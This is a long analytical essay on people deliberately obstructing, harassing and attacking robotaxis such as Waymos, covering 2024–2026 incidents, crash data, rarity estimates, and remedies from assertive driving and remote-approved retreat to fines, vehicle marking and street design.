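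Waymo's advice to passengers has been much the same since at least February 2024, when a man tried to disable a car with a couple inside. *SF couple describes feeling 'trapped' riding in Waymo driverless car* (Pena, 2024) reports that the company said afterwards that riders should remain inside "unless there's an urgent need to exit", because this is often safest. Gazetteer SF describes a video of a later incident that supports the advice, in which men jumped on a stopped Waymo whose passengers, according to the person filming, had got out and been locked out. But the advice leaves passengers to decide what counts as urgent, and an attacker at the door makes leaving more dangerous when they most want to leave.

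### What the people outside wanted

In September 2024, two men exploited a Waymo's caution to keep its passenger from getting away. Amina Green was alone in the car at a red light on Mission Street in San Francisco when a man stood in front of it. KQED reports that he left and came back with a second man, and that both demanded her phone number while she told them to move. The encounter lasted a few minutes. In 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic*, Green says that the car stayed put after the men had gone and drove on only once she had contacted support. In the January 2026 incident, by contrast, the car left as soon as it had room.

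Anders Sorman-Nilsson, an author and speaker on technology, had a similar experience in Los Angeles in May 2025, when five men on e-bikes surrounded his Waymo. They banged on the windows and demanded that he open up, but gave up after about five minutes. He took them for thieves. Locked doors work fairly well against thieves, who need to get in or to frighten the passenger into handing something over.

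They work less well against people who want to damage the car or terrify its occupants. On 9 May 2026, two men stopped a Waymo in San Francisco's Marina District, smashed its windows and climbed on it while a passenger, Sherman Watson, sat in the front. *Incident 1599* in the AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, summarises a July newspaper report on the attack. Watson asked Waymo's remote support staff to move the car, but they declined, as they had during the January attack, when the windows held. He reported a possible cut from the glass, feared that the men would kill him and later sought therapy. Barmann adds that the attack lasted about ten minutes and that Watson could not sound the horn.

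In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless cars to protest against the expansion of the services. Their target was the services rather than any passengers. In June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against the federal immigration agency ICE, people burned at least five Waymos. According to heise online's *Vandalism*, Waymo believed its cars merely happened to be there. Waymo suspended service in central Los Angeles and announced restrictions in San Francisco before protests expected there. Withdrawing the cars keeps passengers away from the crowd but can leave a whole district without robotaxis.

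Some crowds seem to have no demand. *Videos show San Francisco crowd destroying Waymo robotaxi* (Mollman, 2024) describes how people celebrating the Lunar New Year in Chinatown surrounded a Waymo, broke its windows and set it on fire. *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis* (Wang, 2025) reports that people in the Marina climbed onto Waymos and jumped off to cheers in September 2025, and that three of the cars stood still at one point.

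Curiosity can also turn into obstruction. A video from September 2026 shows a man in Austin jumping into the road in front of a Tesla Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. One such jump would be a test, but he ran alongside the car and tried again several times. The car stopped each time, according to Carscoops' *PSA*. Herger (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab Challenged by Idiot*, recalls that Kyle Vogt, the founder of Cruise, had a series of videos of people doing the same to his company's cars.

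Police in Denver suspect one man of obstructing Waymos and throwing eggs at them about 30 times since the company began offering rides there in September 2026. His motive may have been money. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* reports that his car belongs to a fleet that drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft can lease, and suggests that he may be losing income to the robotaxis. This is speculation, since the police have not publicly identified him. One passenger, Jeff Hunley, said that he was "more shocked than scared" and doubted that the man had noticed him, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*.

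### Who bears the harm

**Passengers.** The harm is mostly fear and lost time, and sometimes injury. Late in 2024, Gazetteer SF found no reported case of a robotaxi passenger being violently assaulted or robbed. The attack on Watson's car came close, though the men may have been more interested in the car than in him. The fear can also last. Fulop stopped using Waymo for a while and said he would avoid it at night unless the company changed its policy.

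Green told the men that they were holding up traffic, and the Cybercab briefly trapped a Jeep until its driver changed lanes. On a street where nobody can overtake, the total delay grows with the square of the obstruction's duration. If ten cars arrive each minute and the queue clears at thirty a minute once the robotaxi leaves, a six-minute obstruction delays the drivers behind it by a total of 270 minutes, and a ten-minute one by 750.

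An ambulance in that queue would also be stuck, and the delay would affect a patient in the same way whether the robotaxi was held in place deliberately or stopped because of a fault. None of the deliberate obstructions described here is known to have delayed an ambulance. The documented cases of robotaxis blocking emergency vehicles involved system faults or cars that did not get out of the way.

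**Following drivers.** A person who steps out late can force the robotaxi to brake hard, and the driver behind may not react in time. A driver following one second behind at 30 mph has about 13 metres of space. If she takes a second and a half to react, she travels 20 metres before she brakes. She can still stop in time if the robotaxi brakes gently, at 3 m/s², and she brakes as hard as she can, at 6 m/s². If the robotaxi also brakes at 6 m/s², she runs into it. She is following too closely, as many drivers do.

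A similar crash happened in Denver in August 2026. Waymo said that a driver hit one of its cars from behind while the car was yielding to a pedestrian (Metzger, 2026, *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*). The police cited the driver for following too closely. Nothing suggests that the pedestrian wanted the car to stop for any reason except to cross.

Waymo publishes crash data for 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. The table compares its injury crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

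| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Vehicles collide at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Vehicles collide side to side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Vehicle hits a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |

Waymo's cars had about half as many rear-end injury crashes as expected, which counts against the idea that surprising stops have made such crashes more common overall. But rear-end crashes are where the cars improve least on human drivers, and they make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. This pattern would be likely even if the cars never stopped abruptly, because good software can prevent most of a car's own mistakes but has less influence over the driver behind.

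The totals do not show which vehicle hit the other or why the front vehicle had slowed. Griffith mentions a 2023 study that found self-driving cars twice as likely as human drivers to be in rear-end collisions, a result Waymo disputed with its own data. One possible reason for such disagreements is that operators must report even minor contact, while many small crashes between human drivers never reach the police. Waymo publishes a list of the federal crash reports it used, and those reports include short narratives. Researchers who read the 88 rear-end cases might learn how many began with the car yielding to a pedestrian, though probably not whether the pedestrian was playing with it.

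Someone who has often made robotaxis stop may one day step in front of a vehicle and be hit, because a human is driving, the software fails or there is too little room to brake. This harm is an inference, and there is no data to support it.

### How rare "rare" is

Waymo called the January attack a "rare occurrence". In 2024, it described harassment like Green's as "exceedingly rare" among the 100,000 trips it then provided each week. Neither Waymo nor any other operator appears to have published a count of deliberate obstructions per trip or per mile, so outsiders cannot check these descriptions.

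Waymo keeps at least some records, and one of its investigators told Denver police of "approximately 30 recorded incidents" involving the same suspect, according to Jalopnik. The incidents took place over at most twelve or thirteen weeks. Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu* reports that Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week in November. At that rate, the company gave about six million rides across all its cities in that period, so this one man accounts for roughly one incident per 200,000 rides. This is a rough minimum, because it leaves out everyone else who obstructed a Waymo that autumn.

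Violent attacks are much rarer. The attacks on Fulop's and Watson's cars both happened in the first half of 2026, when Waymo was providing over 400,000 rides a week. Two attacks in that period would be about one per five million rides, but this too is a minimum, because the public learns of an attack only if somebody films it or talks to a reporter.

Even at the higher rate of one incident per 200,000 rides, somebody who takes two rides a week for ten years (about 1,000 trips) would have a 0.5% chance of experiencing one. Waymo would have two or three incidents every week at the same rate, so it can be right that obstruction is rare and still need a better procedure for it. Koopman called rider safety "a scaling issue" that would become more pressing as fleets grew from hundreds of cars to thousands.

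An average over all rides also hides large differences in risk. The attacks on Fulop and Watson happened at night, and police went to the crowd in the Marina shortly before two in the morning. A woman riding home alone from a bar probably faces a higher risk than a commuter at noon. To reassure her, a company would have to publish figures by hour and district.

### Safer without a driver

Some passengers whose robotaxis were obstructed still prefer a car without a driver. Sorman-Nilsson felt safe inside his Waymo and thought a human driver might have panicked and made things worse, or told him to hand over his wallet. Green felt "like a sitting duck" but concluded that Waymo was still safer than ride-hailing services, where drivers had watched videos while driving or made her uncomfortable.

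Both have a point, because riding without a driver removes any danger the driver might pose. Whether that makes a passenger safer overall depends on how often drivers threaten or endanger passengers compared with how often strangers hold up robotaxis. Nobody can make that comparison because there is no public count of the obstructions. Their experiences were also milder than Watson's, and passengers whose windows held may view the absence of a driver more favorably than one whose window was broken.

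### What the cameras are good for

Sorman-Nilsson also took comfort in knowing the car's cameras were recording the men. A recording can help convict an attacker later and may deter people who think about being caught, but it doesn't end an attack in progress. It also may not deter people who are performing for an audience, as several of the crowds described above were.

The recording also belongs to the company. Watson asked Waymo for the footage of the attack on his car, and Barmann reports that the company refused, saying he had given no proper legal justification. The police classed the attack as "malicious mischief". According to Barmann, they could not seek a warrant for the footage unless Waymo, as the owner of the damaged car, wanted to press charges. Watson had feared for his life, but whether the footage would be used as evidence depended largely on Waymo, whose main loss was a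 damaged car.

When Waymo does pursue a case, the results vary. The San Francisco District Attorney's *MAN CHARGED IN CONNECTION WITH MULTIPLE VANDALISM INCIDENTS OF WAYMO VEHICLES* (2025) announced charges against a 45-year-old man, whom Barmann links to four documented incidents. In Denver, the police had photographs and video of the suspect and had traced his car, but Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reports that prosecutors at first saw no crime, on the grounds that he had caused no damage. Waymo disagreed, because taking cars out of service and cleaning them had cost it about $2,000.

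The district attorney's office has since begun to collect evidence of damage. Its first answer treated the case as one about property, which left out the harm to passengers. Hunley lost some time and was never in much danger, but a stranger had deliberately stopped the car while he was inside it.

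## Ways to make stopping harder to exploit

A prosecution in Denver would come too late to help the passengers whose rides the suspect interrupted. Companies, lawmakers and city planners can also act earlier, by changing how the car drives, what its remote staff may do or how people and cars share the street. Nearly everyone who makes a robotaxi stop only wants to cross, so a remedy aimed at the few who abuse its tendency to stop may harm everyone else too much to be worthwhile.

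### More assertive driving

Other people have little reason to give way to a car that waits until the road is completely clear. An assertive car may creep forward at a junction to show it intends to go next, or enter a gap in traffic early so that others have time to adjust. It may also start rolling before a pedestrian has reached the far kerb. It still brakes if somebody moves into its path.

Waymo's cars were driving more assertively by the middle of 2025. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025), which draws on the San Francisco Chronicle, reported in June that the cars had begun to roll at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the roadway. Most human drivers do the same, although it is technically against the rules. David Margines, a product manager at Waymo, argued that assertive driving is more predictable because people expect it of other drivers. He also said the changes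 had made the cars safer, but SFist had not seen the data.

By December, another Waymo manager, Chris Ludwick, was saying that the cars should be "confidently assertive" (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). He said this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, because passive cars become disruptive. For example, a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck now crosses a double yellow line to get past, as a human driver would. Neither manager presented the change as a response to people who take advantage of the cars.

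Jennifer Jeffries, a passenger who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos, used to avoid them for trips downtown but found that they now manoeuvred as well as an Uber driver. A Waymo surprised Marc Schreiber on a crosswalk by starting to accelerate as soon as he had passed its bonnet. Bindley also describes a Waymo that pulled away from a four-way stop alongside another car instead of waiting its turn, and another that police in San Bruno stopped for an illegal U-turn. Ludwick would not comment on individual incidents, so it is unclear which were related to the new style.

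A rolling start can be safe if the car accelerates gently. At 1 m/s², the car is moving at 1 m/s after one second. If it then brakes hard after a half-second delay, it could stop about 1.1 metres from where it started. That is short enough if the pedestrian is already a lane away, but it leaves little margin if she is just past the bumper and turns back for something she has dropped.

Over the 271.3 million miles covered by crash data up to June 2026, Waymo's cars had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had. More than half of those miles came after the first reports that the cars had become more assertive, since a Waymo spokeswoman put the total at 100 million driverless miles in December 2025. The new style has evidently not cancelled the cars' advantage, though the figures can't isolate its effect.

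Assertive driving works on people who are undecided or polite. When a car creeps forward, someone who was unsure whether to cross may wave it through. Assertive driving does much less against people who know that the car will stop anyway. Because the whole fleet runs similar software, anyone who steps in front of one creeping car and sees it stop learns how thousands of cars behave. Waymo's new assertive style also has not extended to attacks. In January and May 2026, its cars still stood where they were while men beat on the windows.

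### Closeness as a penalty

Camara and Fox rejected deliberate collisions as unethical. In *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, they look for a penalty that a car could impose without hitting anyone. Their main candidate is the discomfort people feel when something large comes too near. Drivers already use this discomfort. In an earlier article, Camara and Fox describe driving close to a pedestrian to scare her as a way of telling her to yield, and keeping a distance as a way of inviting her to cross.

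Proxemics, the study of personal space, supplies the distances. Edward Hall proposed in 1966 that people have an intimate zone of up to 0.45 metres, a personal zone of up to 1.2 metres and a social zone of up to 3.6 metres, with public space beyond. Camara and Fox relate these zones to what the car and the pedestrian can physically do. Let v be the car's speed, a its deceleration when braking, w its width and u the pedestrian's walking speed, and let t₁ and t₂ be the reaction times of the pedestrian and the car. The car can no longer stop for her if it is closer than

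vt₂ + v²/(2a).

She can get out of its way by herself if it is further off than

vt₁ + wv/u,

which is how far the car travels while she reacts and walks across its width. Between these two distances she depends on the car to brake, and Camara and Fox call this the trust zone. When the car moves at walking speed, the trust zone matches Hall's social zone to within 4%.

The table assumes the same half-second delay and hard braking (6 m/s²) as the earlier examples. It also assumes a car 1.8 metres wide and a pedestrian who reacts in one second and walks at 1.4 m/s.

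| Car's speed | Too close for the car to stop | Pedestrian depends on the car to brake |
|---|---|---|
| 4 mph | Under 1.2 m | 1.2 to 4.1 m |
| 10 mph | Under 3.9 m | 3.9 to 10 m |
| 30 mph | Under 22 m | 22 to 31 m |

At 4 mph, a car can come up to the edge of what Hall calls a person's personal zone and still stop. At 10 mph, it cannot stop for someone 3.6 metres away, at the outer edge of the social zone. Coming close to people is therefore a safe penalty only at about walking pace, such as in a car park or a crowded street. At 30 mph, a car close enough to make someone uncomfortable in Hall's sense is too close to avoid hitting them.

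The penalty may also be too weak. In the experiment by Soni and Fox, pedestrians behaved as if a collision were as bad as losing three seconds, possibly because they felt uncomfortable close to the vehicle. If discomfort is the reason, a pedestrian who saves ten seconds by stepping out will accept it every time. Closeness to a heavier or faster vehicle might deter pedestrians more, but it would also be more dangerous. Soni and Fox suggest that discomfort may have made some participants freeze when the vehicle was very near. Someone who freezes in the middle of a lane delays the car longer than someone who keeps walking.

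Other small penalties under debate include sounding the horn at people who block the car and spraying them with water. Drivers already use horns, and a short blast also serves as a warning, whereas a jet of water only punishes and could make a cyclist fall.

### Whether a car may threaten anyone

Camara and Fox acknowledge that, under their model, a car that can deter people only by hitting them must occasionally provoke a crash. They warn that the law might treat a resulting death as premeditated, because programmers would have decided on it in advance.

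A defender of the threat could reply that all driving trades safety for time. A city that sets a speed limit of 30 mph instead of 20 accepts some extra deaths so that people arrive sooner. If an automated car already fails to stop once in a million times by accident, failing to stop once in 50,000 times on purpose may look like a difference of degree.

A car travelling at the speed limit tries to stop for a person it has detected, and its engineers try to make failures rarer. If a car instead carries out a threat not to stop, it drives on even though it has detected the person and has room to brake. Its engineers would also have to keep the risk high enough for people to fear, because otherwise the threat would have no effect.

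Threatening pedestrians with even a tiny chance of a collision is hard to justify, even when judged only by its consequences. Suppose pedestrians would step out 100 million times, delaying a passenger by five seconds each time, and a 1 in 50,000 chance of being hit deters 99% of them. Passengers would save about 16 years of waiting in total, but a million pedestrians would still step out and cars would hit 20 of them. That is one person hit for roughly every nine months of waiting saved, spread over millions of passengers who would each have lost five seconds.

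The objection is weaker against a car that edges forward but would always stop, since nobody is in danger as long as the software and brakes work. Driving uncomfortably close to someone is an intermediate case, because it frightens them without their consent even if the car stops. Camara and Fox compare this with Facebook's experiment of showing some users sad news without their consent, which many people condemned as unethical in 2014. They find almost no precedent for machines that deliberately harm members of the public, even slightly, and regard the legal position as unclear.

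In a joint consultation in November 2018, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked when an automated vehicle might "edge through pedestrians". They cited the argument that a car can make no progress without "a credible threat of a non-zero probability of causing some collision". A human driver who has right of way may sometimes edge forward through people crossing in front, but should not do so if they are standing around a casualty lying in the road. The commissions noted that software may find it harder to tell these situations apart. They asked whether a vehicle should ever drive towards a pedestrian who risks being touched and possibly injured if she does not move.

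The commissions had reached no view, which Cycling Scotland (2019) welcomed given the state of the technology. Others thought the commissions should not have asked. Forbes' *Law Commission asks if driverless cars can nudge pedestrians* said that cynics might wonder why nobody consults burglars about burglary. Fox was among the respondents, according to a list published by the Scottish Law Commission.

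The same consultation quotes a United Nations resolution under which automated driving systems should "endeavour to safely tolerate errors" by other road users. The consultation applies this principle to whether a car may be programmed not to swerve onto the pavement, but it is also a good principle for answering the consultation's question here. A pedestrian who steps out when she should have waited has made such an error. A car may signal to her that it is about to go, but her safety should not depend on whether she understands the signal.

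### Getting away from an attacker

Waymo's rule that a car stays put while someone is close to it also protects someone who is attacking it. To make an exception for attacks, the car would have to recognise an attack reliably and have a safe path to drive away.

Software could detect possible signs of an attack, such as blows to the bodywork, attempts to open a locked door, or a person who stays in front of the car long after everyone else has crossed. But a bystander who has seen somebody under a stopped robotaxi may also bang on its windows, shout and refuse to step aside. If the software classified her as an attacker and drove off, the car could drag the person underneath, as a Cruise robotaxi once dragged a pedestrian.

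False alarms would outnumber real attacks because attacks are so rare. Suppose that one ride in five million involves a violent attack, which is the rough minimum for early 2026, and that 20 people come close to the stationary car during an average ride. There would then be about 100 million harmless encounters for every attack, and a detector that misjudged one in 100,000 of them would raise about 1,000 false alarms per attack. Software should not drive at anybody on such evidence, but a person could check every alarm. At 400,000 rides a week, the 1,000 false alarms would be spread over about twelve weeks, or roughly eleven a day across the fleet.

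How sure that person needs to be depends on where the car would go. Reasonable suspicion is enough for reversing or turning into space that the sensors show to be empty, because this does little damage if the suspect is harmless. Driving towards somebody could kill them, and even a confirmed attack can hardly justify that while the doors and windows keep the attacker out. Watson's case is harder, because the men had broken the windows of his car. A human driver might have accelerated towards them in panic and explained it afterwards, but a company that programmed the same response would be choosing it deliberately, in advance and for every street.

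Robotaxis often cannot retreat. Their sensors may be unable to confirm that the ground beside the wheels is clear, and at a red light there may be another car close behind. They could leave more room in front when they queue, to steer around someone, but other drivers would fill the gap. Waymo's tool for moving a stopped car works at 2 mph, which anyone can keep up with on foot, but few people could run beside a car for long at the 10 mph that Tesla allows its remote drivers.

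Making it easy for a robotaxi to escape would also give strangers a new way to influence it. If it left when someone hit its window, a person could hit the window to take its parking space or to strand a woman about to get in.

The most promising change is to give remote workers the authority that the support worker lacked in January 2026. A company could let a trained supervisor authorise the car to move away once cameras show a clear path. It could also shorten the distance a person must keep from the car before it may move. Koopman doubts that call-centre staff could drive a car out of such a scene, but this matters less if they only approve a path that the software has planned. Supervisors would still sometimes be wrong, and companies may prefer a rigid rule so that they do not have to defend a worker's judgement in court.

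Passengers could have a horn, a loudspeaker and a button that connects them directly to the supervisor, so that they can attract help without moving the car. Watson could not even sound the horn. Letting passengers steer or accelerate would be much riskier, because a drunk or impatient rider could push through an ordinary crowd. A passenger's alarm could move the case to the front of the queue, while the supervisor and the software decide whether the car moves.

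### Cameras, fines and the law on obstruction

Deterrence depends on how likely offenders think a penalty is, and automated cars could make a penalty far more likely because they film everyone who steps in front of them. The threshold formula shows how strong this effect could be. If the fine equals an hour's pay, or 3,600 seconds of a pedestrian's time, and she expects to pay it once in every 360 crossings, the expected fine per crossing is worth ten seconds. That cancels everything she gains by stepping out, even if the car always stops.

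A fine for making automated vehicles stop would deter too many people. It would keep a hurried commuter on the kerb as surely as a man who wants to frighten passengers, and the man might care less about the money. Camara and Fox call a cash fine the purest form of penalty in economic terms. They also cite reports of Chinese authorities penalising jaywalking in general. Shenzhen reportedly displayed jaywalkers publicly and tested face recognition to send them fines, and Hubei province reportedly sprayed them with water.

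The same technology raises two legal problems in Europe. A car that recognises individuals, for example to predict who will step out again, processes personal data, which requires consent under data protection law, according to Camara and Fox. A car that bases its predictions on age, gender or clothing avoids identifying anyone but may be discriminatory. It could also be dangerous, because software that classed teenage boys as likely to be bluffing might brake later for one who had not seen the car. It would be less intrusive to delete footage of ordinary crossings quickly, keep footage only after an attack or a long obstruction, and give the victim access to it as well as the company.

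Existing laws already prohibit some of the ways people could exploit a vehicle that stops for them. Section 21950 of California's Vehicle Code forbids pedestrians to stop or delay traffic unnecessarily while in a crosswalk. In Britain, the 2018 consultation lists several offences that would cover interference with an automated vehicle, including obstructing free passage along a highway, damaging a vehicle and tampering with one. It also notes a gap in Scottish law. Section 22A of the Road Traffic Act 1988, which applies in England and Wales, covers obviously dangerous interference with vehicles or traffic signs, while the Scottish equivalent covers putting things on the road or on signs but not interfering with vehicles.

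The Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart asked whether a new offence might still be useful to label such behaviour as unacceptable. In their final report of January 2022, the headings on wrongful interference cover tampering with the vehicle's mechanism, taking a vehicle without authority and an aggravated offence of causing danger to road users, but simple obstruction has no heading of its own (Scottish Law Commission (2022)).

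A special offence of obstructing an automated vehicle would have a political drawback. The activists who immobilised driverless cars in San Francisco in 2023 were objecting to the services themselves, and a heavier penalty for blocking a robotaxi than for blocking a bus would give robotaxi companies more protection from protest than bus companies. General obstruction laws avoid this problem, and courts can consider how long a blockade lasted and whether anyone was trapped. However, enforcement of those laws mostly doesn't treat the passenger as a victim. In Denver, a charge based on holding a person in place would have fitted what happened to Hunley better than one based on damage to the car.

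### Marking automated vehicles

A lamp or label can show people that a car is automated. A pedestrian then knows that waving to the person behind the wheel may be pointless, and a police officer knows to look for the company's telephone number. But a teenager can also use the marking to pick out a car that is likely to stop if he jumps in front of it.

Some evidence supports both effects, but little of it concerns lamps. Lyu and colleagues tested a text label that drew looks but did not speed up decisions. But in the field study by Soni, Reddy and colleagues, drivers took smaller gaps in front of a car they believed was automated. In the survey by Liu, Zhai and Li, viewers judged cutting in front of an automated car less harshly only when reminded that it was automated. A permanently visible lamp might serve as such a reminder.

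For *Vulnerable road users and the coming wave of automated vehicles*, Tabone, de Winter and colleagues (2021) interviewed sixteen human-factors researchers, chosen largely for their publications and citations. Most thought that external displays would improve encounters between automated cars and pedestrians, but they advised against text and instructions, and expected the car's motion to remain the main cue. Jonas Bärgman of Chalmers University said that displays would make it easier to convey a vehicle's status and let people predict what it would do. He also expected pedestrians to cross because they know the cars will stop, which would make the cars less mobile than human-driven ones, at least at first, but he evidently did not think this outweighed the benefits of displays.

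Current rules are patchy. In Germany, Mercedes-Benz is dropping the Level 3 system that would need its turquoise lamps. California abandoned its proposed outside signal for fire crews and requires only a light inside the cabin.

Marking cars as automated makes little difference for robotaxis, which people can already recognize by their roof sensors and empty seats. It matters more for privately owned cars that look like any others. If these are unmarked, pedestrians can't easily tell them from human-driven cars and so are less likely to exploit their stopping. But a manufacturer that benefits from this uncertainty is relying on pedestrians' fear of being hit. It would be better to mark these cars and accept that some people will test whether they stop.

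The most useful signal may be one that shows what the car is about to do. A light showing that the car will not move until someone releases it would help a firefighter kneeling beside a robotaxi, without giving an attacker any information he could not see for himself. A light showing only that the car is automated is less useful to both of them.

### Streets that settle who goes first

Planners can reduce how often road users have to bargain, and Millard-Ball describes two opposite ways to do it. A city can keep cars moving by removing crosswalks, fencing off the pavement from the road and enforcing jaywalking laws more strictly, or it can favour walking by giving pedestrians more of the street and moving passenger drop-off points to the edges of its shopping districts.

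Fences are effective against people who cross on impulse, but they delay everyone who crosses on foot. If the nearest gap is 100 metres away, someone going to the shop opposite has to walk an extra 200 metres, which takes about two minutes and 20 seconds. Suppose that 200 people an hour make this detour to spare 600 cars an average wait of four seconds. The pedestrians lose almost eight hours in total, while the people in the cars save 40 minutes if each car carries one person. In the interviews by Tabone and colleagues, worries about the cost of building and maintaining the infrastructure also tempered most of the researchers' enthusiasm for separating automated cars from pedestrians.

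Traffic signals give pedestrians and cars separate turns to use the road. On a street where two people a second step out independently, a car that yields to all of them waits 101 seconds on average. A signal with a 30-second pedestrian phase caps the wait at 30 seconds, provided that pedestrians stay on the kerb during the cars' phase. People who know that every car will stop have less reason to obey the signal, so it works best where pedestrians already customarily wait for it.

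A cheaper device is a flashing beacon for pedestrians. Geoffrey Fowler, the journalist who recorded Waymos driving past him at a crosswalk, proposed one that would signal his intention to cross "to both humans and robots", according to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*. Pressing a button before crossing would give the software an earlier and clearer cue than seeing someone step off the kerb.

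On streets where pedestrians have priority throughout, cars must drive slowly and give way. This largely removes the contest over who goes first, because drivers and passengers do not expect priority there. If drop-off points moved to the edge of a district, people who have difficulty walking would lose most, so a city would need exceptions for them, as well as for deliveries and ambulances. A group could still surround a taxi on such a street, and the taxi would have even less room to leave.

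### Who was there first

Crossing in front of a car that will stop is exploitation only if the car had the right of way, and often it doesn't. At the Munich zebra crossing that Lee and colleagues observed, more than a quarter of drivers did not slow down for the pedestrian, although she had priority. In CityLab's *How Driverless Cars Could Empower Pedestrians*, Millard-Ball says that in most urban areas pedestrians "have many more rights than they actually assert". Some don't cross even when they have the light, because they are afraid of being hit. Where drivers used to take advantage of pedestrians by not yielding, a robotaxi that always yields lets pedestrians use the priority they already have by law.

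In its response to the British consultation, Cycling UK (2019) argued more broadly that the introduction of automated vehicles should be an opportunity to ensure that people respect the existing rules and to write new ones. It said the Highway Code should place more responsibility on the road users who create the most danger, and manufacturers should program their vehicles accordingly. On this view, pedestrians' new confidence is one of the main benefits of automation, and making the cars more assertive would remove it.

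The argument is persuasive at crossings, and often in the middle of the block too. If a woman saves ten seconds by stepping out and a taxi's one passenger loses five, their combined wait is shorter than if she had stayed on the kerb. But if a bus carrying 40 people stops for the same five seconds, they lose 200 seconds in total to save her ten. If so many people step out that traffic stops moving, they also hold up the bus that other pedestrians are waiting for. These stops also delay passengers who ride because they cannot walk far.

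Whether crossing for convenience is exploitation depends on who has priority and how many others have to wait, and a city can change who has priority by redesigning the street. Blocking a car to frighten its passenger is exploitation regardless of either. Remedies that make every pedestrian trust the car less, such as having it move closer to them or pose a real threat, take away a large benefit from many people to deter a few. They are also least effective against someone who has already decided to stand in the way.

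| Remedy | Honest crossers | Attackers | Passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive driving that always stops | Less comfortable; smaller margin if they turn back | Little effect once they know it is a bluff | Faster trips |
| Closeness as a penalty | Frightening; safe only at walking pace | Probably too weak to matter | Some time saved in crowds |
| Real threat of collision | Injuries, mostly among people who misjudge it | May deter some; others could die | Time saved at an unacceptable price |
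| Retreat approved by a remote supervisor | Small risk from a wrong decision or an undetected person | Lose control over when the car leaves, if there is room | Shorter attacks |
| Horn and alarm for passengers | Occasional nuisance | Attract attention | Some influence over getting help |
| Cameras and fines | Loss of privacy; fines for harmless crossing if the rules are too broad | Deter those who fear identification | Evidence afterwards; little help during an attack |
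| Marker lamps | Know what they are facing | Can pick out private automated cars more easily | Possibly more testing and delay |
| Fences | Long detours | Stop impulsive people only | Faster trips |
| Priority for walkers | Easier and safer crossing | No deterrent | Slower trips and a longer walk to the door |
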